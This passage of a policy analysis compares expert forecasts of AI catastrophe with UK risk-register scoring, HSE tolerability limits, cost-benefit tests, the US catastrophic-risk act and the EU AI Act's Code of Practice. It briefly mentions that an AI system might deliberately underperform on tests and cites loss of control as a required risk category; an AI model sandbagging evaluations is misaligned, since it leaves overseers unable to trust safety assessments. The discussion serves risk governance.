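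A better reason might be that there is too little evidence to assess the risk, which the earlier method paper from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry lists as one of the grounds for leaving a risk out. This rule keeps speculation out of the register, but it also favours familiar dangers over new ones. The government does not require past cases for every entry. For example, it scores a "nuclear miscalculation" between other countries, though no country has ever started a nuclear war by mistake.

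Jarvis's reference to a separate AI register is a partial answer, since a specialist department may understand these scenarios better than a general emergency planner. But hospitals, water companies and local emergency planners use the National Risk Register to decide what to prepare for, so a scenario listed only in another department's internal register is of little use to them.

### Where the expert estimates would fall

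If the government added an entry and used the published forecasts to score its likelihood, the Delphi panel's estimate of a 21.5% chance of a catastrophic outcome from dangerous capabilities over five years would fall in the 5% to 25% band, beside pandemics. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow, which would fall in the lowest band.

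| Estimate | What counts as a catastrophe | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel: 21.5% | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | 4 |
| Institute's panel, slow progress: 0.08% | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | 1 |
| Institute's panel, rapid progress: 1% | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | Between 2 and 3 |

The panels' thresholds differ from each other and from the register's. The register's top impact level, 5, starts at about 1,000 deaths in the UK. The Delphi threshold for deaths is a million worldwide. The UK has slightly less than 1% of the world's population, so if those deaths were spread evenly, about 8,000 would be in the UK, well above the threshold for a 5. The financial threshold is a $100 billion loss. The UK has roughly 3% of the world economy, so its share might be about $3 billion, which would score only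 4.

Some outcomes that the Delphi study counts as catastrophic would therefore fall short of the register's top level. Many disasters that the register counts as catastrophic would also be far too small to count as catastrophic in the Delphi study. One example is an AI-assisted attack that killed 5,000 people in Manchester and caused modest economic damage. Neither panel estimated the chance of an event that kills more than 1,000 people in the UK or costs the country tens of billions of pounds, so the government would have to ask experts for that estimate to score an AI entry properly.

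The register also does not distinguish between disasters of the size that the AI forecasts cover. Each step on its scale for deaths is about five times larger than the last. If the scale continued, 8,000 deaths would score 6, and the loss of a tenth of the UK's population, nearly 7 million people, would score 10. On the actual scale both score 5, as does an event that kills 1,001 people. This may not matter much for planning hospital beds, because any of these events would overwhelm ordinary services, but it matters a great deal for deciding how much to spend on prevention.

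The length of the forecast is a smaller problem. Some harm from dangerous capabilities would be deliberate, such as a terrorist using AI to help make a weapon, and the register would assess that risk over two years. If the yearly risk is constant, a 21.5% chance over five years is equivalent to about 9% over two, which is still in the 5% to 25% band.

The wide bands are useful when the evidence is this poor, because even a large error in the estimate may not change the score. If the Delphi panel had overstated the probability fourfold, the true figure would be about 5.4% and the score would still be 4. But the bands can also hide progress. With pragmatic mitigations, the panel's estimate fell by nearly half, to 12%, which still scores 4.

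The way officials define the scenario can also change the score. The Delphi estimate covers every way that dangerous capabilities might lead to catastrophe, while a department writes one reasonable worst-case scenario. If ten independent, equally likely scenarios made up the 21.5%, each would have a chance of about 2.4% and a likelihood score of 3. A department could reasonably score the whole group or one scenario, but it would have to make the same choice for AI and pandemics before comparing them.

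### Why a high rank did not prepare the UK for Covid-19

For years, the UK government ranked a pandemic among the most serious risks to the country. Before 2023, the pandemic scenario in the National Risk Register was an influenza-like illness. According to the 2025 register, planners assumed that preparations for influenza would help against other airborne diseases, since those also spread quickly and have few immediate countermeasures.

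The assumption was partly right, but it encouraged officials to neglect other possibilities. The 2017 register had a separate entry for emerging infectious diseases, with an estimate of several thousand people falling ill and up to 100 dying. By the end of 2023 the UK had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid-19. The government had identified the risks of an influenza pandemic and of a new infectious disease, but had not planned properly for a new disease on the scale of an influenza pandemic.

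Even the plans for influenza had known weaknesses. In October 2016 the government rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in a three-day exercise called Cygnus. The exercise report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a pandemic that severe. Officials began to fix the problems, but some of the work stopped when the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

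The Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, published in July 2024, that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticised the risk assessment for relying too heavily on a single influenza scenario. Planners had concentrated on coping with the effects of a disease and thought too little about stopping its spread. They had also paid too little attention to how one risk can worsen another and to the people who would suffer most, and their plans were only weakly connected to the assessment. The Inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios, considering prevention, and taking account of what the country could do in an emergency.

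The UK government published its response in January 2025, according to its later progress update. When assessing risks, departments now use more varied scenarios where the effects would differ substantially, and they collect information on how each scenario would affect vulnerable people. Officials can now update a risk in the classified assessment when the evidence changes, rather than waiting for a periodic review.

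The pandemic scenario has changed most. The Cabinet Office reports that the government now takes account of all five routes by which a disease can spread and has held the UK's largest national pandemic exercise. In the 2026 register, the government plans for an unknown pathogen, "disease X", that causes illness in up to half the population. The government has also begun to assess its response capabilities separately from the likelihood of particular events.

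These changes address many of the Inquiry's criticisms of the method, but they don't yet show that the country is ready. Cygnus was also a large exercise, and it correctly identified serious problems. Better evidence would be the government fixing the problems that the new exercise found, and continuing to do so when more urgent work needs the same staff.

If a future entry for AI used a cyberattack as its only scenario, departments might prepare backup systems and recovery teams that would not help against an AI-assisted biological weapon. They could also repeat the mistake of planning for the consequences of an event while doing little to prevent it. That would be especially serious for a loss of control over AI, because people might have no reliable way to regain control.

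### The US assessment of global catastrophic risk

The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of its annual defence bill. The Act requires an official estimate of risks much larger than those on the UK's scale. It covers events that could seriously set back civilisation worldwide or cause human extinction, and names severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from emerging technologies.

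The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal emergency agency, to coordinate the assessment. Their report must include experts' estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately. It must also include estimates for the most worrying individual threats where these would be feasible and credible, so officials need not invent a number when they have no good basis for one.

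The first report was due in December 2023, but the research organisation RAND published it in October 2024, as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It covers AI and the five other threats that the Act names. It concludes that the overall risk of a global catastrophe has been growing in recent years and will probably keep growing over the next decade.

RAND describes AI partly as an amplifier of other dangers, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The UK similarly treats AI as an aggravating factor. But RAND also considers more direct harms, such as AI destabilising economies, governments and critical infrastructure, or people losing the power to shape their own future. RAND does not give a probability for an AI catastrophe.

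As a result, officials have a better account of what could go wrong, but they cannot compare AI numerically with an asteroid impact, whose frequency astronomers can estimate. RAND's caution is defensible given the quality of the evidence. But the Act called for expert estimates rather than proven frequencies, so RAND could still have asked a panel of experts for theirs and published the full range with a warning about how uncertain they were.

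Within 180 days of receiving the assessment, the government had to add a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe to its federal emergency plans, and then test the strategy in an exercise. If counted from the publication of RAND's report, the deadline passed in the spring of 2025. The federal government does not appear to have published the strategy.

The Act requires a new assessment only once every ten years, and the next US assessment isn't due until after 2030. Unless US officials choose to act sooner, they will have no updated estimate under the Act during the period that the Delphi panel was asked about. The UK, by contrast, can revise a score whenever the evidence changes.

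## Safety limits and cost-benefit tests applied to the estimates

The UK's risk matrix can show that one danger is more serious than another, but it does not set a level above which the government must reduce a risk or stop the activity that causes it. Safety regulators do set such levels, called tolerability limits. They also use cost-benefit tests, which compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. The published AI estimates are more than a hundred times one well-known British limit, but the regulator wrote that limit for chemical sites, and it is not obvious how to apply it to a worldwide technology.

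### How safety regulators set limits

Engineers have asked "how safe is safe enough?" since the early days of nuclear power. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the question to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and a pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis. Starr recognised that scientists can estimate the size of a risk, but that how much risk a society should accept depends on public values.

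Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three regions in its 2001 document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. If an activity gives a member of the public a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, HSE considers the risk unacceptable and would normally rule the activity out whatever its benefits. It considers a yearly risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies the same framework to nuclear sites.

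HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the case of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to nearby residents, and after some improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE describes its numbers as guidelines to interpret with common sense.

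The US Federal Aviation Administration says that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) converts this to one such failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single plane. Because the limit is per flight-hour, it allows more failures as total flying time grows. A fleet flying 50 million hours a year at this limit would average one such failure every 20 years.

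*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) identifies three main ways in which regulators set risk limits. Some look at the risks people already accept in everyday life, such as driving. Some weigh costs against benefits, although few do so systematically. Most seem to copy another industry or country. Limits for accidents that kill many people sometimes vary far more than physics can explain. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances is 1 in 10,000 a year, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times lower.

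### The AI estimates against the British limit

HSE's criterion for 50 deaths is easy to apply to AI because the Forecasting Research Institute used the same number in its question about a smaller disaster. On the rough reading given earlier, the median expert's answer implies a 15.5% chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. The table spreads both this chance and the Delphi panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities evenly over five years.

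| | Over five years | Per year | Multiple of HSE's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's limit: 50 deaths in one accident | 0.1% | 0.02% | 1 |
| Forecasting panel: 50 deaths or $100 billion | 15.5% | 3.3% | about 165 |
| Delphi panel: over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion or comparable intangible harm | 21.5% | 4.7% | about 235 |

Both estimates exceed the limit by so much that their exact values don't change the conclusion. The forecasting panel's estimate would have to be about 155 times too high, and the Delphi panel's about 215 times too high, for the true probability to meet the limit. Forecasters may well be wrong by a factor of five or ten, but correcting for that would still leave both figures far above the limit.

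The comparison needs one correction, because HSE counts only deaths, while both panels also counted financial losses. A cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. But even if only one in ten of the events the panels considered would kill 50 people, the yearly chance of an event that deadly would be about 0.3%, or 16 times HSE's limit.

The panel gave much lower estimates for a far larger disaster, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08%. Over the four and a half years that remained when the panel answered, that is about 1 in 5,600 a year, which is just inside HSE's limit. But that limit is for an accident that kills 50 people, and this disaster would kill more than 800 million. If progress is rapid, the estimate is 1%, which puts the annual risk at roughly 11 times the limit.

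Regulators usually demand that larger accidents be rarer. A simple rule keeps frequency times deaths constant, so an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. Extended this way, HSE's criterion would allow an accident killing a million people only once in 100 million years. Every published estimate of the risk of an AI disaster that size is far higher.

### Why a chemical site is a poor model for AI

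HSE warns against applying the criterion this broadly. The criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The AI estimates cover every AI system in the world, but the criterion covers a "single major industrial activity" at a time, such as all of a company's chemical plants on one site, a pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods.

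The forecasting panel's 3.3% yearly risk for AI covers a whole worldwide industry, so it is not comparable with the 0.02% yearly limit for one site. By 2009 Britain had about 1,400 major hazard sites. If each were exactly at the limit, the country should expect an accident killing 50 or more people every three to four years. The chance of at least one in any given year would be about 24%, seven times the panel's figure for AI. Most sites are far safer than the limit requires, so the expected accident rate is lower than this.

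A fairer comparison would give each developer or each AI model its own share of the risk. If ten companies contributed equally to the panel's 3.3%, each would be responsible for about 0.33% a year, still more than 16 times the limit. Each share would fall to the limit only if there were about 165 equal contributors. Since only a small number of companies build the most capable models, each company's share would probably still exceed the limit.

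HSE's limit on individual risk avoids the problem of counting sites because it applies to one person's chance of dying. For an AI disaster, that chance is the disaster's estimated yearly probability multiplied by the share of the world's population it would kill.

| Estimate | Average person's yearly risk of death | HSE region |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting panel, rapid progress: a tenth of humanity dies | 1 in 4,500 | Unacceptable |
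| Forecasting panel, slow progress: a tenth of humanity dies | 1 in 56,000 | Tolerable only if as low as reasonably practicable |
| Delphi panel, if every catastrophe killed exactly 1 million | 1 in 170,000 | Tolerable only if as low as reasonably practicable |

By this measure the Delphi figure is no longer intolerable, because a million deaths is a small fraction of eight billion people. The forecasting panel's 1% chance implies the highest individual risk of the three estimates, although that panel looked the more reassuring of the two. To judge AI by existing limits, a regulator would first have to decide whether to protect the average person or to prevent large disasters. HSE does both, and says that public concern about disasters often matters more than the individual limits, which "rarely bite".

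Nuclear regulators also have a detailed model of how an accident would happen, which AI regulators lack. An operator draws an event tree, starting from a fault such as a burst pipe and branching at each point where a safety system might work or fail. A fault tree then traces each system's failure back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. Engineers estimate the probabilities from operating records, component tests and expert judgement. AI developers cannot yet do this, because nobody designed the inside of a large AI model part by part.

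*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared five industries and found that all of them combine probabilities with pass-or-fail tests. An aircraft, for example, must be able to climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that failure is. The paper argues that AI needs the same combination, but accepts that developers can't yet give such guarantees for systems whose workings they don't understand.

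Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, "likely triggering mandatory mitigation requirements". Such a risk would be intolerable under limits on large accidents, since it is about 100 times HSE's criterion. It is less certain that mitigation would be mandatory, even for chemical plants. HSE estimated in the late 2000s that about 50 British sites exceeded the criterion. Yet its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major accident hazards, describes a policy of not enforcing risk reduction where the only concern is the number of people an accident could kill. HSE instead asks operators to take cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily, and expects larger improvements when old plant needs replacing.

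Outright bans are rarer still. One of HSE's few examples is 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen whose physical properties make exposure very hard to control. If the risk from AI exceeds a limit, a government therefore has good reason to demand an explanation and better safeguards, but it would need a further argument to stop the technology altogether.

### Proposals for numerical limits on AI

Koessler and colleagues give an example of a limit a regulator might set, which is that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They call this a risk threshold and leave the numbers blank. They distinguish it from a capability threshold, which concerns only what a model can do, and a compute threshold, which is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Computation is easy to measure but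 is a very rough guide to danger.

They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level without extra safeguards, and then base most decisions on those capabilities. A company can test whether a model helps people plan an attack much more reliably than it can estimate how many attacks will follow. The risk threshold would still influence decisions, because the company would use it to set its capability thresholds.

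Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an uncomfortable result, that the risk was acceptable. A common unit such as expected deaths also lets a regulator check that a company is not spending heavily to reduce one danger while accepting a much larger risk from another. But a company that has to stay below a limit has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates themselves, or require separate outside assessors for each step, so that nobody can easily adjust the total.

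Later work has mostly refined the idea without settling on a number. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives an illustrative limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, but it does not specify how serious the damage would be. This limit would allow one such attack every ten years on average, which few electricity regulators would accept if the attack caused a long national power cut.

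Companies have not set explicit risk limits either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of 7% for setting a risk tolerance because the framework stated no acceptable level of risk and only implied one through its capability thresholds. The review recommends that companies state the maximum probability and severity of harm they will accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found the same reliance on capability thresholds across the industry.

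Many developers also judge only marginal risk, which is the extra risk that a new model adds to some baseline. This makes sense for cyberattacks, which happen with or without AI, but total risk can grow unnoticed if the baseline keeps rising. For example, if five companies release models in turn and each model adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a major attack, every company can meet a one-point limit by comparing its model with the previous one, even though the total chance rises by five points. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a company could excuse its own recklessness by assuming its competitors will be reckless. A regulator could avoid both problems by setting one baseline for the whole industry and limiting the total increase above it.

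*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that the public, not engineers or companies, should decide the acceptable failure rate for each high-risk use of AI. Standards bodies would turn that rate into a technical requirement, and developers would have to show statistically that their systems met it. This could work well for failures that are frequent enough to measure. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, one can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a medical system fails less than once in 10,000 cases would therefore take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

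Experience alone can't verify a limit on catastrophes, because it would take about 15,000 years without a disaster to show that disasters happen less than once in 5,000 years. Nuclear engineers instead test components separately and calculate how they might fail together. A limit on AI catastrophes would need a comparable model.

Experts at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris disagreed over whether it is too early for such limits. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a blog post that shares its title with the earlier paper, reports that some participants objected to copying nuclear and aviation limits because AI systems change constantly, have many uses, and have caused few recorded accidents to estimate risks from. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when engineers began discussing limits for it. This is a fair reason to start choosing limits now, but it doesn't give regulators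 a way to tell whether a particular model meets them.

### Models that could supply the numbers

A quantitative risk model breaks a disaster into steps and estimates the probability of each. Touzet and colleagues describe a simple version that multiplies three probabilities: that an AI system has a dangerous capability, that someone then misuses it, and that the misuse then causes the harm. If these are 80%, 10% and 5%, the chance of the disaster is 0.4%. An official who sees all three estimates, and not just the final 0.4%, can tell which assumption matters most to her and ask for better evidence about it.

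The steps need to connect to something developers can measure. In one study that Touzet and colleagues review, researchers showed cybersecurity experts progressively harder tasks that a language model could solve. For each level of difficulty, they asked how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. The answers convert a test score into a probability that attackers complete that step. Touzet and colleagues treat a capability score as an input to a risk model, because the score alone doesn't measure how many people would attempt an attack or how much damage they would do.

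*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) extends this to complete attacks. The model starts with the risk from each type of attack without AI, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. It then separately estimates how AI changes the number of attacks, their success rate and the attackers' choice of targets. A Bayesian network combines the estimates by linking events so that the probability of each depends on the ones before it. The estimates came from two Delphi exercises, one with human experts and the other with language models playing the part of experts.

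Breaking the risk into steps may not produce better numbers than asking for the answer directly. In a LessWrong discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one commenter guessed that cybersecurity experts would do better if researchers told them everything a new model could do and then asked for the yearly risk. Errors in the steps multiply, so if all three probabilities in the earlier example were three times too high, the result would be 27 times too high. Treating the steps as independent causes another error, because an attacker skilled enough to complete the first step is more likely to complete the second.

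Researchers could test this disagreement on ordinary cybercrime by asking one group for step-by-step estimates and another for a direct forecast, then comparing both with actual losses a year later. Until someone does, the main advantage of a risk model is that outsiders can see what it assumes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps the steps that could lead to six kinds of AI catastrophe, without giving probabilities. Policymakers can use such a map to see where a safeguard might interrupt those steps, but not to judge whether a risk exceeds a limit.

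Like the underwriters' scenarios, the totals from these models leave out disasters that nobody has thought of. Touzet and colleagues add that the estimates could become less accurate as AI improves, since an AI system might deliberately perform badly in tests, or become too good for the tests to distinguish it from its predecessors. A regulator has reason to act if a risk model puts a system well above a limit, but a result just below the limit is much weaker evidence that the system is safe.

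### What the Delphi estimates are worth in money

A limit tells an operator when a risk is too high. It doesn't say whether a particular measure is worth buying, which is the purpose of a cost-benefit test. A measure passes if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* > *C*

where *p*₀ is the probability of the harm without the measure, *p*₁ is the probability with it, *H* is the size of the harm in money and *C* is the cost of the measure.

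In the Delphi study, pragmatic mitigations lowered the panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities by 9.5 percentage points, from 21.5% to 12%. The size of the harm is less clear, because either $100 billion in losses or 1 million deaths would meet the study's threshold.

Cost-benefit tests put a dollar value on preventing a death, which economists derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks to their own lives. US federal departments have used values of about $13 million in recent years. At that value, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $13 trillion.

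| Harm at the threshold | Value of the harm | Expected saving over five years |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion in losses | $100 billion | $9.5 billion |
| 1 million deaths | $13 trillion | about $1.2 trillion |

The second saving is 130 times the first, although both use the same experts' probabilities. A $50 billion package of safeguards would cost more than it saved by the first calculation and far less than it saved by the second. Both figures are rough minimums, because a catastrophe could be much worse than the threshold and safeguards would also prevent some smaller harms.

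The true value depends on how much of the fall comes from deadly outcomes, which the experts did not say. Even if only 1% of the fall came from million-death catastrophes and the rest from $100 billion losses, the expected saving would be about $22 billion, with more than half of it from the deadly cases. At 10%, the expected saving would be about $132 billion. Before anyone puts these estimates into a budget, researchers should ask the panel for separate probabilities of deaths and financial losses. Doing so would improve the calculation more than narrowing the range around 21.5%.

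The savings are also for the whole world, while a government usually counts only the benefits to its own citizens. The UK has about 3% of the world economy, so it might expect to save less than $300 million of the $9.5 billion. It has slightly less than 1% of the world's population, so its share of the $1.2 trillion would be roughly $10 billion. Each country would therefore pay for too little protection unless others agreed to share the cost.

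The 9.5 points are also the effect of an unspecified package, so they don't show what any single measure would achieve. Without that information, an agency can use a break-even calculation to find how large an effect would justify a measure's cost. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the US Office of Management and Budget's guidance for such analyses, recommends this when an agency can't put a reliable value on an important benefit. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the 2023 revision and restore the 2003 version. To break even, a $2 billion testing programme would have to reduce the probability of a $100 billion loss by two percentage points. If the programme were meant to prevent a catastrophe that would kill a million people, a reduction of about 0.015 points would be enough. An official may find it easier to judge whether testing could do that much than to say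 how large its effect would be.

In the middle region of HSE's framework, a company can refuse a precaution only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a regulator took that to mean more than three times the benefit, a measure with an expected saving of $9.5 billion would be compulsory at any cost up to $28.5 billion. This could be a reasonable rule for AI developers, since they pay for the precautions but most of the people protected are not their customers.

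### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones asks what share of its income a society should give up to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, in which the United States faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output through lost economic activity. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large.

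If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. If the risk is spread over 10 to 20 years, that would justify spending $5,000 to $10,000 per person each year, provided the spending removed the risk completely.

Jones's full model drops that last assumption. Society divides its income between consumption and reducing the risk, and each extra dollar of safety spending achieves less than the one before. Society should keep spending on safety until another dollar would do as much good if people consumed it instead. He finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year on safety is justified under a wide range of assumptions, even if the lives of future generations are given no weight.

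The amount worth spending depends on how well the spending works. If it removed only a tenth of the 1% risk, the basic calculation would justify $500 to $1,000 per person a year, or roughly 1% of US output. If nobody knew how to reduce the risk, the right amount would be close to zero, however large the risk was. The size of the risk matters just as much. The forecasting panel's 1% estimate for rapid progress is the chance that a tenth of humanity dies, so the average person's risk of death is 0.1%, a tenth of the risk in this example.

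Jones's result is a good argument for finding out which safeguards work, because their effectiveness is the input with the least evidence behind it. It is a weaker argument for spending 1% of national income immediately, because the money might go to research that achieves little or to safety work that companies would have paid for anyway.

### Tiny probabilities and lost benefits

Cost-benefit tests can give absurd results when the harm is large enough. At $13 million per life, the deaths of all eight billion people would be a loss of about $100,000 trillion. A measure with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing this would be worth about $100 million. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance, so almost any project could qualify if its supporters described a frightening enough scenario. Counting future generations would make the problem worse, because the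 possible loss would have no obvious upper limit.

The objection doesn't apply to the Delphi figures, since a fall of 9.5 percentage points is not tiny, but it does apply to some of the lowest estimates for human extinction, where the whole case for acting may rest on a probability that no method can measure. Officials could sensibly ignore any claimed reduction that is too small for the available evidence to detect. They should also consider whether a measure could increase the risk. Strict rules in one country might move development to a less careful one, and if the chance of that is also about one in a billion, the two effects could cancel out.

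HSE similarly recognises that fixed limits, including its own, can lead regulators to plan around worst cases that "bear little resemblance to reality" and to impose precautions at disproportionate cost. But it also points out that a pure cost-benefit test sets no upper limit on risk, so regulators could allow a sufficiently profitable activity to endanger anyone. It therefore uses limits and cost-benefit tests together.

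A cost-benefit test also counts the benefits of AI that people lose because of a safety measure. If a rule costs companies $2 billion to follow and delays products worth $15 billion, its full cost is $17 billion. It fails the test if the expected saving is $9.5 billion and passes easily if the saving is $1.2 trillion. The lost benefits can also include lives. For a catastrophe that would kill a million people, the fall in the Delphi estimate is equivalent to an expected 95,000 lives saved. If the same safeguards delayed a medical treatment and 100,000 people died as a result, they would do more harm than good.

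The benefits of AI are as hard to estimate as the catastrophes. Maritime regulators have used companies' revenues to judge how much good an industry does, and set its acceptable level of risk accordingly. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because a company's revenue may not include much of the value of a scientific discovery. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to follow its survey on major risks with one asking its panel about the benefits of AI, which could give officials estimates of both from the same people.

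Lost benefits count most against measures that stop or slow many uses of AI at once. They count much less against a few weeks of testing before a release, or stronger security to prevent the theft of a model, because people would still get nearly all the benefits a little later. If such measures were cheap and likely to work, a government could approve them on the $9.5 billion figure alone and leave the argument over the $1.2 trillion figure until it considers proposals to halt development.

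## Laws on catastrophic AI risk in the European Union and US states

Laws in the European Union and California require AI developers to look for catastrophic risks, decide what to do about them and tell officials what they found. The laws don't set a numerical limit on risk like the one HSE uses for chemical sites. They cover some of the dangers that most worried the Delphi panel, such as AI-assisted weapons, but barely address others, such as the concentration of power.

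### How the EU defines systemic risk

The EU's AI Act applies special duties to the most capable general-purpose AI models because of the "systemic risk" they may pose. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this term, and it defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. This is close to expected harm, although the Act doesn't require multiplying the two.

A systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that rely on the models.

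The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths, a sum of money or a probability. Recital 110, an explanatory note at the start of the European Union's Act, gives examples, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harm to democratic processes or economic security. Many outcomes far below the Delphi study's threshold would qualify.

The first condition makes the set of systemic risks change as the technology advances. Suppose that in 2026 only three models can help a novice make a nerve agent, and that by 2029 several hundred can. The danger to the public has probably grown, but it is no longer specific to the most advanced models, so a developer could argue that it is no longer a systemic risk. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act builds uncertainty into the law by making systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category. Some flexibility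 is useful in a law about a technology that changes every few months, but a company and a regulator can read the same words differently, and courts may take years to settle who is right.

In practice, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for these models criticised this threshold in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the rules for about 5 to 15 companies, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, add tests based on capability, or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

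The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. These rules might therefore not cover a company that kept its most dangerous model for its own researchers, at least until it offered the model to customers.

### What the Code of Practice asks a developer to do

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to comply. A company can refuse to sign it and show compliance by other means, and signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. The Act's duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Shortly before then, the European think tank interface (2025) described them as the world's first binding requirements for safety evaluations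 and systemic risk assessments.

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will manage these risks. It must then go through four steps at least once before it puts a model on the market.

The company first identifies the risks. Every signatory must include four, which Chin lists as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The company must also list other possible systemic risks and decide which ones its model poses. Under the Code, it should consider features such as how quickly a harm would spread and how hard it would be to reverse. The Delphi study's severity ranking left out reversibility, among other considerations. For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

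The company then analyses each risk. It gathers evidence such as incident records, forecasts of technical trends and the views of expert panels, and it tests the model itself. Testers might check whether the model can find flaws in software or guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. Some of the tests must be open-ended, to find capabilities that nobody anticipated. The company uses all this evidence to estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

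In the third step, the company compares the estimate with risk tiers, levels of danger it has defined beforehand. For biological weapons, the first tier might cover models that explain what is already in textbooks, the second models that help a trained scientist solve a difficult problem, and the third models that can take a novice through the whole process. The framework must describe the safeguards each tier would require.

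The company can then release the model if every systemic risk is acceptable by its own criteria. If not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or hold the model back. Before release, it must send a report on what it did to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

After releasing a model, signatories monitor how people use it, run lighter tests at points they have set in advance, and review the framework at least every 12 months. They must review the framework sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable.

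### Who decides what is acceptable

CSET, the Georgetown centre where Lohn works, points out that each provider chooses the level of risk it considers acceptable, so one company may tolerate more than another. The main restraint is that a company has to define measurable tiers in advance, so that it can't quietly relax its standards when a profitable model fails a test.

That restraint is limited because a company can rewrite its framework. The Code requires the company to record the date of each change and the reasons for it, and to give the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days of confirming it. The regulator can therefore see when a company changes its standards, which is an improvement on private deliberation. But a company can still raise its risk tolerance a month before a launch if it has an explanation the AI Office will accept.

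The Code does not require a percentage either. A company must estimate probability and severity, but it may do so in words, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for severity. Two companies could both write "unlikely" when one means 2% and the other 20%. The AI Office could ask what they meant, and would need to before comparing their estimates or adding them up.

Expert forecasts have a more definite role elsewhere in the Code. For each risk with tiers, a signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and combined forecasts. It must explain its assumptions.

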